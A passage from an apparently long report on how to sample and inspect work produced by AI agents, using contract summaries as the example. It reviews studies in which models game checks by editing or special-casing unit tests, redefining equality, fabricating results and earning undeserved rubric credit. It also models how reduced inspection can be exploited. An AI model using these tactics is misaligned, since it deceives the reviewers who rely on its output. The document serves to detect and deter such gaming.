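METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The usual method also depends on METR catching the cheating, since any cheating attempt it misses still counts as a success.

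Contract reviewers can face the same choice. Suppose a sample of 80 has two summaries with wrong dates and four more whose dates are right only because the agent copied them from last year's summaries without opening the new contracts. If the reviewers count those four as defective, the total is six and the lot fails, but if they count them as good, the total is two and it passes. Leaving the four out shrinks the sample to 76 and, if the agent copies mainly when a contract is hard, skews it toward easier contracts. METR lost its data on several of the longest and most informative tasks this way.

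It is unclear how far this finding applies to ordinary deliverables. The tasks were all software, with automated scoring that a model could attack directly, whereas a contract summary has no hidden test suite to extract. METR says only that it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup, and that prompts and task wording can change the rate. Research results are closer to ordinary work, and Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation cases of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results. Those cases don't show how often this happens.

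### How often agents exploit a check, and how often reviewers notice

The best source for rates of gaming is an experiment in which honest work could not pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) started from two existing sets of programming tasks. Each task has a written specification and some *unit tests*, short programs that check whether the code gives the right output. The researchers altered the tests to contradict the specification. For example, if the task was to write a function that recognises prime numbers, an altered test might require the function to report that 7 is not prime. The researchers told the models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by breaking these instructions.

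On 349 tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed the tests 76% of the time when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and 54% of the time when the tests contradicted one another. On 103 simpler tasks, each with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9% of the time. Models passed by editing the tests or by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, counted how many times the test had called it, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

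The researchers then had two other models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, look for the cheating in records of the agents' work. On the simpler tasks, the models caught 86% to 89% of it. On the software projects, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. If reviewers' sensitivity fell similarly, from 88% to 50%, the chance of accepting a contract lot with 10% defectives would rise from 2% to 23%.

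Some of the cheating came with a plausible excuse. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 was supposed to stop a program from relying on two outdated settings. It instead gave them priority, as the faulty test required, and said that it was preserving compatibility with older versions. The reviewing model accepted this explanation. A contract reviewer might similarly accept "no fixed end date" for an agreement whose end date appears only in an annex.

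The high rates don't carry over to ordinary deliverables, because these tasks were designed to be impossible for an agent that follows its instructions, whereas an agent can summarise most contracts correctly. Still, Zhong and colleagues also found cheating in the original, unaltered tasks. They read some of the records that the reviewing models had flagged there, and most contained cheating, but they don't give a rate for it. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may behave better or worse. Within the Claude family, newer models cheated less than an older one, while OpenAI's models showed less improvement.

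A few contract tasks do resemble the experiment's altered tasks. If an automated check rejects any summary that leaves the termination date blank, an agent summarizing a contract with no termination date can pass the check only by making one up. The experiment gives some reason to review summaries of such contracts first.

### Faults that count the same but cost different amounts

A single count of defectives is a fair guide to the harm in a lot only if the mix of faults stays roughly the same. Suppose a misspelt name costs the company $5 to correct later and a wrong cancellation date costs $20,000 on average. A lot with 30 misspelt names costs $150 and passes the (80, 2) plan about 57% of the time. A lot with ten wrong cancellation dates costs $200,000 and passes about 95% of the time. An agent that moved its effort from dates to names could therefore pass much more often while costing the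 company far more.

Separate limits for each class of defect reduce this problem, and the Department of Defense also allows a limit on a single kind of defect, such as wrong cancellation dates. But a sample of 80 can easily miss a rare fault. Some faults in each class are also easier to reduce than others, and an agent's operator can reduce those first.

An agent can also move a fault from one class to another. If the criteria class a wrong date as critical and a vague one as minor, an agent can write "cancellation requires notice" wherever it is unsure of the date. This isn't always bad, because a vague summary may send the reader back to the contract, while a wrong date probably won't. But if the agent does this in every difficult case, the number of critical faults falls to zero and the summaries become useless for the contracts where people most need them.

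There is field evidence that agents can meet the requirements that are easy to count and miss others. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, compared an agent's conversations with its written instructions. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and, in 2025, guided people through four sessions of career planning. Language models labelled all 17,930 turns from two studies, after the researchers had tested them against human coders. The larger study gave these results:

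| Instruction | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Complied in 72% of replies |
| End with a set procedure | Complied in 98% of sessions |
| Don't be overly agreeable | Praised the person in 51.7% of turns |
| Ask gently challenging questions | Challenged the person in 1.2% of turns |

An inspector who looked only at the endings would have passed nearly every session, though 55% of the participants were never challenged. The praise figure falls to about a third of turns if brief openers such as "Great" are excluded. The low rate of challenge stands out more. In the smaller study, the prompt didn't ask for challenges and the rate was 1.1%, so asking for them seems to have made no difference. The human coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge, but challenges were rare under any reading of the label.

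The paper's title slightly oversimplifies its findings, because in the smaller study the agent also broke rules that could be checked by counting. It was told to ask one question at a time, but it asked for several answers in 39% of its turns, and only 7% of sessions reached the required 15 participant responses.

Counting broken instructions would also have been a poor guide to harm. The agent's praise broke its instructions in about 3,600 turns of the larger study, but had no link to any outcome that Nepal and colleagues measured. Pressing people to decide was the one behaviour that did have a link, and an inspector looking for breaches would have missed it because the instructions called for it. Among 107 participants, the more often the agent pressed people, the more doubt they reported about their careers afterwards, even after allowing for their earlier doubts. The pressing may not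 have caused the doubt, because the agent repeated its question when people hesitated, and hesitant people may have ended up more doubtful anyway.

These results don't show an agent gaming an inspection. Nobody was inspecting the conversations as they happened, and writing short replies may simply have been easier for GPT-4o than disagreeing with people. Nepal and colleagues suggest that training and benchmarks reward whatever a program can score, which would produce the same pattern in many agents. Their results come from conversations with one older model, and a written summary may be easier for an agent to get right than a conversation. But whether an agent is gaming the inspection or is just better at the countable rules, a checklist of countable features passes work that fails in other ways.

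### Working to the limit

The standard plans work best when the producer tries to make every unit good and sometimes fails. A producer who knows the AQL may treat it as an allowance for defects and stop improving after reaching it. The Department of Defense rejects this reading of the AQL, but whether a producer has reason to do better depends on what better work costs.

Suppose an operator can make the agent more accurate by paying for a stronger model and more checks. The company takes only accepted lots, so the operator cares about the cost per accepted lot, which is the cost of producing a lot divided by its chance of acceptance. The production costs in this table are invented. The last column uses the rejection rates that Brown and Rutemiller calculated for the 1963 switching rules, and leaves out the cost of a halt.

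| Defect rate | Cost of producing a lot | Cost per accepted lot, (80, 2) alone | Cost per accepted lot, with switching rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| 1% | $900 | $944 | $937 |
| 2% | $700 | $892 | $1,046 |
| 4% | $500 | $1,334 | $2,242 |

The operator's cheapest choice under (80, 2) alone is a defect rate of 2%, twice the AQL. The switching rules make 2% more expensive, which brings the cheapest choice down to 1%. They give the operator no reason to go lower, because a lot with 1% defectives already passes about 95% of the time. Reducing the rate to 0.1% would cost the operator $263 more for each accepted lot. The result could differ with other costs, and if accuracy were nearly free, the operator would have no reason to stop at 1%.

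This calculation concerns the people who run the agent, but the agent can also respond to the check itself. Zhong and colleagues usually let agents submit up to ten solutions and told them which tests had failed. Compared with a single submission, repeated attempts with feedback raised the average success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but also the average rate of cheating on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

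Stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating much more on the simpler set with contradictory tests than on the software projects. On the simpler set, it cheated in 92% of tasks under a loose prompt, but in only 1% under a strict prompt that told it to stop and explain if a test looked wrong. On the software projects, a strict prompt only reduced its cheating from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent end the task by asking for human help lowered that rate from 54% to 9%, but did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests completely almost eliminated cheating, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks.

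A contract-summarising agent, by contrast, can't rerun the reviewers' inspection ten times before delivering, and it won't know that last week's lot failed unless somebody tells it. But the operator knows, and can edit the prompt until lots pass. The agent may also have the written criteria, because they help it check its own work. These criteria also reveal which fields reviewers will check, so a gaming agent can neglect everything else.

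### Good records and bad lots

Producers with a good record get lighter inspection. Brown and Rutemiller calculate that, at an AQL of 1%, a producer with a steady defect rate of 0.25% has an average sample of 33.4 units. Since normal inspection takes 80 units and reduced inspection takes 32, that producer spends about 97% of its time on reduced inspection. This saves work at little risk if the producer is steady. According to the foreword to the Department of Defense's 1989 standard, the whole method is based on a series of lots from a stable environment.

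If the agent's defect rate then jumps to 5%, reduced inspection is much less likely to catch the change, partly because a lot with two defectives in its sample of 32 still passes, although reduced inspection then ends.

| Result for a lot with 5% defectives | Normal inspection | Reduced inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Lot passes, and the inspection level stays the same | 23% | 52% |
| Lot passes, but the next lot gets normal inspection | Does not apply | 27% |
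| Lot fails | 77% | 21% |

In all, the lot passes 79% of the time under reduced inspection. An agent that starts under reduced inspection and stays at 5% gets an average of 1.8 lots accepted before one fails, compared with 0.3 without the good record.

An operator could exploit this. Suppose the agent works at a defect rate of 0.1% for ten weeks, which almost always qualifies it for reduced inspection. It then works at 5% until the company returns to normal inspection, and starts again. Each cycle averages about two bad lots, of which 1.6 pass. About one in seven accepted lots is therefore 5% defective. The average across all accepted lots is still about 0.8%, which is within the AQL of 1%, so a manager who watched only the long-run average would consider the agent satisfactory.

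None of the studies by METR, Zhong and colleagues, or Nepal and colleagues showed an agent doing this or followed one through changes in the level of inspection. An accidental version seems more likely. Once the agent has a good record, somebody replaces its model with a cheaper one without telling the reviewers, so they don't apply the rule that a change of model ends reduced inspection.

Work can also get worse for reasons unrelated to inspection. In the larger study by Nepal and colleagues, 82% of the agent's replies kept to the length limit early in a session, but only 62% did after the fifteenth turn. An inspector who judged the agent by its first few replies would have overestimated the rest. Sampling at random from the whole session would have avoided that mistake, but even a random sample of last month's lots can't establish how well the agent will work this month.

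### Random errors, shared faults and gaming

The table compares three agents whose lots each have 5% defective summaries. The first makes random slips, the second misreads one contract template the same way every time, and the third, the gaming agent, neglects the clauses that reviewers seldom read. Reviewers recognise all the defective summaries from the first two agents but only a fifth of those from the gaming agent.

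| | Random errors | Shared fault | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance under normal inspection | 23% | 23% | 95% |
| Chance of acceptance under reduced inspection | 79% | 79% | 99.6% |
| Use of a defect found in the sample | Little help with the unread summaries, if the defect rate is steady and known (Mood's result) | Points to every other summary on the same template | May lead to the repair of visible faults while the hidden ones remain |
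| Severity of the defects | Varies by chance | Much the same for every affected summary | Shifts towards faults that reviewers miss or class as minor |
| Likely effect of a rejection, if nobody changes the agent | Similar defect rate next week, on different contracts | Same fault next week on the same template | Same hidden faults next week, most of them unrecognised |
| Value of a good record | High while the model, prompt and contracts stay the same | High until the number of contracts on that template changes | Low, because the record covers only the faults that reviewers recognise |

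## Designing inspection for a producer that responds to it

A company whose agent may be gaming the inspection can borrow methods from ticket inspectors, tax auditors and arms inspectors, who expect that some of the people they check will try to deceive them. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes quality control, which deals with random accidents, from inspection games, in which an opponent acts strategically. The theory began with arms control in the 1960s and now covers auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance (*Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002).

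### When cheating stops paying

In the basic game, a producer either follows the rules, which brings neither gain nor loss, or cheats. Cheating brings a gain G if the inspectors miss it and a loss L if they catch it. If β is the chance that they miss it, cheating stops paying when

$$(1-\beta)L>\beta G$$

The left side is the chance of being caught times the loss, and the right side is the chance of escaping times the gain. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the condition for a state that has signed a disarmament treaty, but it applies equally well to the people who run an agent.

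Suppose the operator can save $2 on a summary by telling the agent to skip the contract's annexes. Reviewers read 8% of the week's summaries and recognise the fault in half of the affected ones they read, so each affected summary has a 4% chance of being caught. The operator's loss when caught must be at least 24 times the gain (0.96/0.04), or $48, to remove the incentive to skip the annexes. If the reviewers correct the summary without reporting the fault, the operator loses nothing and still has a financial reason to skip them.

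If the operator skips the annexes of ten contracts, reviewers have about a 34% chance of catching at least one case. If one discovery costs the operator the $20 saved on all ten, a further penalty of roughly $40 is needed to make cheating unprofitable. A penalty of $50 per lot would therefore deter both an operator who cheats once and one who cheats ten times.

### Announcing the policy and hiding the draw

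Inspections deter only if they happen, and an inspector who expects honest behaviour is tempted to skip them to save money. Avenhaus analyses this problem for ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If the fare is f, the fine is b and checking one passenger costs e, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour when inspectors check a share f/b of passengers and a share e/b travel without paying. With a fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1.20 per check, inspectors check one passenger in 20, 2% of passengers dodge the fare, and the fines exactly cover the cost of the checks.

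In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that fare inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers often recognise the inspectors before the inspectors reach them. An operator who knew which summaries the reviewers would read could evade inspection in a similar way, which is one more reason to draw the sample after the lot closes.

Inspectors can do better by announcing a policy and credibly committing to it, which game theorists call *inspector leadership*. In Avenhaus's model with false alarms, the inspected party then behaves legally, but without the announcement it would cheat some of the time. The company could tell the operator that reviewers will read 80 summaries every week and what the penalty for a discovered deception will be, but keep secret which summaries they will read.

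The switching rules make this commitment harder to keep. Under reduced inspection, reviewers read only 32 summaries, so their chance of catching a single deceptive one falls from 4% to 1.6%. To deter deception as well as before, the loss would have to rise from 24 to about 62 times the gain. A company that worries about gaming should either forgo reduced inspection or raise the penalty while reduced inspection is in effect.

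*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) considers how to schedule inspections when there are fewer inspections than periods and the producer can count the inspector's visits. Suppose a company can do only one thorough audit in four weeks, the audit would uncover any cheating that week, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from cheating undetected. The best schedule has a one-in-five chance of an audit in the first week. If the audit hasn't happened yet, the chance rises to one in four in the second week and one in three in the third, and the audit is certain in the fourth.

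If the company commits to this schedule, the operator behaves until the audit takes place. After that, nothing deters cheating for the rest of the four-week period, which is 1.2 weeks on average. The company could hide whether the audit has taken place, or give each week an independent one-in-four chance of an audit. With independent draws, the operator can never rule out another audit, but the penalty must be three times the gain from cheating, and about a third of four-week periods will have no audit at all.

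### Suppliers who choose their quality

Research on purchasing treats the defect rate as something the supplier chooses after seeing the buyer's sampling plan. In *The Effect of Acceptance Sampling and Risk Aversion on the Quality Delivered*, Starbird (1994) calculated the quality a risk-averse supplier would deliver under different plans. In these calculations, the risk of rejection led suppliers to improve quality, so buyers could have an economic reason to sample even when they had no statistical reason to.

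This is an answer to Deming and Mood. Even when reading 80 summaries provides no information about the other 920, the operator may be keeping the defect rate low because it expects some to be read. If a company stopped sampling because the results had become predictable, the defect rate could rise.

The producer's incentive depends on the penalty for defects that pass inspection as well as on the sampling plan. Starbird (1997), in *Acceptance sampling, imperfect production, and the optimality of zero defects*, adds a fixed cost to the supplier for every defective unit that reaches the buyer, and derives the conditions under which perfect work is cheapest. In the earlier example, which used invented production costs, an operator facing (80, 2) chose a defect rate of 2%. If the company charges the operator for every defective summary that passes inspection, the cheapest of the four rates becomes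 0.1% once the charge exceeds about $31.

To collect that charge, somebody has to discover the defect later and trace it to the operator. If that happens to one defect in five, the charge must be about $155 to have the same effect. The hidden faults that reviewers miss are the least likely to be discovered later, so the operator would still have the least reason to fix them.

A bonus could replace part of the charge. In Starbird's model (*Penalties, rewards, and inspection*, 2001), rewards and penalties are substitutes when the buyer samples, and the amount needed depends on the inspection policy. The buyer could also pay only for good units, an arrangement that Baiman, Netessine and Kunreuther (2012) compare with contracts that set an acceptable quality level. But in their version the manufacturer inspects every part perfectly at no cost. If a reviewer recognises half of the gaming, an operator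 would still receive full payment for most of it.

These are models of rational suppliers, and they don't show how often real ones behave this way. A summary of research funded by the National Science Foundation describes real suppliers who cut quality where it was hard to see. Some Chinese toy makers used paint or parts with high lead levels to save pennies, and the recalls of 2007 cost toy importers millions of dollars. The researchers found that a well-designed inspection plan could give suppliers a strong incentive to maintain quality, particularly when they also shared the cost of any damage. The plan also has to include a test that can detect the defect, since checking the colour of the paint won't reveal lead.

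### How nuclear inspectors size a sample

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states haven't diverted nuclear material from declared stocks. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the agency's inspectors want a high chance of finding at least one falsified item if somebody has removed a significant quantity of material, roughly enough for a bomb.

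If d of the N items are false and inspectors check n of them, each false item has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping. The chance that all d escape is roughly the product of these chances, so inspectors set

$$\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^d=\beta \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad n=N\left(1-\beta^{1/d}\right)$$

where β is the chance they accept of missing every one. For ten falsified summaries in 1,000 and a β of 5%, the formula gives 259 readings. The exact hypergeometric calculation gives 258.

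The company has time to review 80 summaries, which would be enough only if at least 36 were false. The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every false item they check. If they recognise only half, they need to read about 518 summaries to catch one of the ten false ones.

Choosing d is the hard part. The IAEA derives it from the amount of material needed for a bomb and the amount in each item. The company would have to decide how many deceptive summaries it could tolerate before the harm became serious. It might not be able to tolerate even one wrong cancellation date, which is another reason to check that field in every summary.

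*Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how the IAEA accounts for different ways of cheating. Somebody could take a large amount of nuclear material from a few items, a smaller amount from more items, or a trace from a great many. Inspectors choose a measurement method and a sample size for each of these. An agent's operator could similarly submit a few wholly invented summaries, or a hundred that each leave out one awkward clause.

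Lee and colleagues criticise the method for assuming that all items in a group are alike and that every falsified item has a defect of the same size. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines items that differ in mass, which changes how many a cheat needs to falsify. Contracts differ far more than fuel pellets do. One supply agreement may be worth more than 500 office leases, so the company should group contracts by value and calculate a sample for each group. Avenhaus notes that such a scheme should put more inspection effort into groups where cheating is more profitable, and that cheating concentrates in those groups too.

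### A few much deeper checks

Nuclear inspectors take quick measurements of many items and precise measurements of fewer. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, shows how to calculate the sample sizes. Quick measurements miss very small diversions, but anyone diverting such small amounts has to take them from many items to get enough material, so a small sample measured precisely has a good chance of including one of those items.

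A deep check of a contract summary could mean reading the whole contract and its annexes, checking every statement in the summary against them, and reviewing the log of what the agent opened. If 100 of the 1,000 summaries omit an awkward clause, about 30 deep checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one of those summaries. Ordinary reviewers might read all 100 and miss almost every omission.

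If a deep check takes as long as four ordinary readings, five a week would use 20 of the 80 readings, and the company would need a weaker plan, such as (60, 1), for its ordinary sample. Five deep checks have a 41% chance of including at least one of the 100 bad summaries, and 20 over four weeks have an 88% chance. The company would usually learn of a widespread trick within a month, but by then people may have relied on several lots.

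Deep checks are poor protection against rare deception. If only ten summaries are false, five deep checks have about a 5% chance of including a false one. Deep checks are best for finding what the ordinary reviewers overlook, which the company can then add to the ordinary criteria.

### Criteria the agent is not shown

Hiding the inspection criteria from the agent makes it harder for the agent to neglect whatever reviewers don't check. But it can also make honest work worse, as Zhong and colleagues found with coding agents.

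A compromise is to give the agent every requirement but conceal which ones reviewers will examine closely. Suppose there are 20 requirements, and each week, after the lot has closed, reviewers pick five at random to examine closely. If the agent neglects one requirement, reviewers have a 25% chance of examining it in a given week and a 90% chance of examining it within eight weeks. The agent can still check its own work against the full list.

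The weekly draw makes more work for reviewers, who have to learn a new set of close checks every Friday, and it makes results from different weeks harder to compare. Only requirements that stay the same each week should count towards the acceptance number. The secrecy also fades if the five come from a fixed rotation, or if operators can work out from detailed rejection reasons how reviewers examine each requirement. The draw doesn't cover qualities that nobody wrote down as requirements.

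### Seeded defects that look like gaming

Seeded defects measure reviewers' sensitivity only to the kind of defect seeded. Seeding changed digits, for example, doesn't show how well reviewers would catch an agent that games the acceptance criteria. To measure that, the company needs seeds that meet the wording of a criterion but fail its purpose.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models to satisfy AI graders that marked answers against written criteria. They then classified 53,447 cases in which a grader gave credit for a criterion but three stronger AI judges all disagreed. The contract examples in this table are adaptations.

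| How the answer earned undeserved credit | Share of cases | Seed for a contract summary |
|---|---|---|
| It met only part of a requirement | 36.0% | Gives the notice period but leaves out where to send the notice, when the criterion asks for both |
| The grader read something into it that it didn't state | 34.6% | Says that "the usual renewal terms apply" without giving the renewal date |
| It was on the right topic but too vague, or about something slightly different | 29.4% | Says that the contract limits the supplier's liability, when the criterion asks for the amount |

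The proportions were nearly the same for a weak and a strong grader, although the weak one made about seven times as many of these mistakes. Seeds of these kinds should therefore remain useful if the company upgrades its AI reviewer. All the graders and judges in the study were models, so human reviewers may have different weaknesses.

Good seeds of this sort take longer to make than changed digits because somebody has to read the contract and think of an evasion that a busy reviewer would accept. If reviewers catch a fifth of these seeds instead of half, their chance of catching at least one of ten deceptive summaries in a lot falls from 34% to 15%. The company should hide the seeds from the operator, who could learn from them which tricks reviewers look for.

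### Rejecting a lot on one clear deception

The (80, 2) plan accepts a lot with up to two defects in a sample of 80, whether those defects are deceptive summaries or misspelt names. In the example with ten skipped annexes, reviewers would have to recognise three cases to reject the lot, and the chance of that is about 0.6% if the lot has no other defects. To deter the cheating, rejection would have to cost the operator more than 160 times the total gain. If one recognised case were enough to reject the lot, rejection would have to cost only about twice the total gain.

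Financial auditors also draw samples, and ISO (2022) offers sampling plans for auditing accounts as well as for inspecting goods. Auditors make a similar distinction. ISA 240, the international auditing standard on fraud, distinguishes fraud from error by whether the action behind the misstatement was intentional. Auditors who find a misstatement must consider whether it points to fraud. If it does, they must reconsider other parts of the audit, especially how far they can rely on what managers have told them, because one instance of fraud is unlikely to be the only one.

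Reviewers can't easily tell whether an agent's false statement served some purpose or was an accident, so the company could judge by evidence rather than intent. Suppose a summary cites page 14 of an annex, but the log shows that the agent never opened it. Whatever the reason, the citation is false evidence of a check, and the agent's other citations may be equally worthless. The company should reject the lot and investigate, as the 1963 military standard allowed for a single critical defect.

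Reviewers who apply this rule loosely will reject honest lots. If they wrongly see deception in one honest summary out of 1,000, they will reject 7.7% of honest lots on that ground alone. In Avenhaus's model, false alarms also weaken the deterrent, because cheating must leave the operator worse off than honest work does, even after counting the losses that false alarms impose on honest work. A second person should therefore confirm each case from the log before the company rejects anything.

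Once the company defines a deception by what the log contains, a program can check all 1,000 summaries for it, so the limit of 80 readings no longer matters for that kind of deception. But an agent can open an annex without using it, and an operator who resents the rule may find reasons to keep shorter logs. The company should control the logging itself and reject work that has no log.

### Whether a penalty reaches the agent

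These calculations all assume a producer that weighs gains against losses. The operator can do that, but an agent that starts each contract with no memory of earlier rejections can't respond to them. A penalty can affect the agent only through text in its prompt, its training, or an operator who changes how it works.

There is some evidence on penalties in the prompt. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) placed language models in hierarchical games and varied how visible punishment was. These were the rates of deception for three of the models:

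| Model | Transparent punishment | Hidden punishment | Anonymous punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 0.0% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Gemini | 4.2% | 11.3% | 7.3% |

DeepSeek never deceived in any of the three conditions. Accountability made no difference to Qwen, which deceived in about 21% of cases whether punishment was transparent or anonymous. The changes for Claude and Grok are small, and playing a game is very different from summarising contracts. Still, the differences between models are a reason not to assume that a warning that works on one agent will work on its replacement.

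In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a marketplace in which language models wrote product listings and competed for sales. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings, even when instructed to be honest. The researchers then gave each seller a reputation that fell when complaints exceeded the number expected by chance, and a lower reputation meant fewer sales.

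The penalty changed the models' behaviour when the researchers added a short note to the prompt after each fall in reputation, reminding the seller to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have reduced them. These sellers then invented far less than sellers who could lie without losing reputation. A placebo with the same timing didn't explain the effect, and stating the reputation rule in the prompt didn't produce the same self-correcting reasoning. The company could try this by adding the reasons for last week's rejection to the agent's prompt.

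The marketplace penalty also grew with reputation. Buyers scrutinise a trusted seller less and complain less often when it misleads them, so the penalty for each excess complaint was set about 4.6 times as high for a top-rated seller as for one with no reputation. The military switching rules do not increase the penalty for abusing a good record.

The company can test whether its own agent responds to the prospect of inspection. It runs the same set of past contracts through the agent twice, once with a warning that reviewers will check the annexes and reject the lot for a false citation, and once without. If deep checks find fewer faults with the warning, the company should include it with every contract, not just the ones reviewers will read. If they find no difference, any deterrent has to work through the operator.

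### Training on inspection verdicts

Reviewers' verdicts label pieces of the agent's work as good or bad, so they could serve as training data, but training on them can also reinforce the reviewers' mistakes. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, for example, an automated checker accepts or rejects a model's answers, and training makes the accepted kind more likely, including any wrong answers the checker accepts.

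Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the share of answers that are correct is p(1 − q). Suppose training raises p from 80% to 95% and q from 10% to 30%. The share of correct answers then falls from 72% to 66.5%, but the model looks better to anyone who checks only the acceptance rate.

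Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, produced an extreme case with a small language model. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint passed the check. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

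They also proved that the training record, which contains the prompts, the answers and the checker's verdicts, can't reveal the problem. The record would look the same whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were wrong, and collecting more verdicts from the same checker doesn't help. If the company's reviewers always accept a certain defect, no analysis of ordinary pass rates will uncover it. The company needs another source of information about correctness, such as deep checks.

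Adding such information worked well in the experiment. The researchers audited some of the accepted answers to find out whether each was correct, and adjusted the training to make the wrong ones less likely. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of test answers were correct, and when they audited a random quarter, 95.2% were. The audits were always right, though, and the task was artificial, with a shortcut planted in every prompt. Auditing a quarter of a lot of 1,000 summaries would take 250 deep checks, or 50 weeks at five a week.

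The result also depends on how many undetected errors the model makes at the start. In the researchers' simpler simulations, correctness rose along with acceptance when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose and then declined, and when half were wrong, it declined throughout. A company would need to know the rate of hidden defects in its accepted summaries to tell which case is closest to its own.

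The experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues is closer to contract review because it used written criteria and open-ended medical and science questions. They measured how often all three stronger judges rejected a criterion that the model had just learned to satisfy.

| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
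| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

So a better grader greatly reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. These figures may understate undeserved credit, because they count only cases where all three judges disagreed with the grader. The judges aren't a perfect standard, although they agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

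Better grading also didn't make up for incomplete criteria. With the stronger grader, judges who used the written criteria preferred the trained model's answers, but judges who assessed the answers overall preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. An agent trained this way on contracts might mention every clause on the checklist but get more of them wrong. Somebody should therefore compare some summaries from before and after training, without using the checklist, and say which they would rather rely on.

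A company that never trains a model can cause the same drift by keeping whichever prompt passes inspection most often. Deep checks would be a sounder basis for that choice. In the earlier example, where the two prompts produce 4% and 10% defective work, 30 deep checks of each would find about one and three defectives, a difference that could easily be chance. Doing 200 of each would find about 8 and 20, a much clearer difference, but would take all of the reviewers' time for 20 weeks.

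It would use less of the reviewers' time to deep-check and correct the summaries of 200 old contracts once, which takes them ten weeks, and then test each new prompt against those summaries in the same way as an edited prompt. The operator shouldn't have access to the corrected summaries or be able to test prompts against them without limit, because the prompts would soon fit those 200 contracts better than any others.
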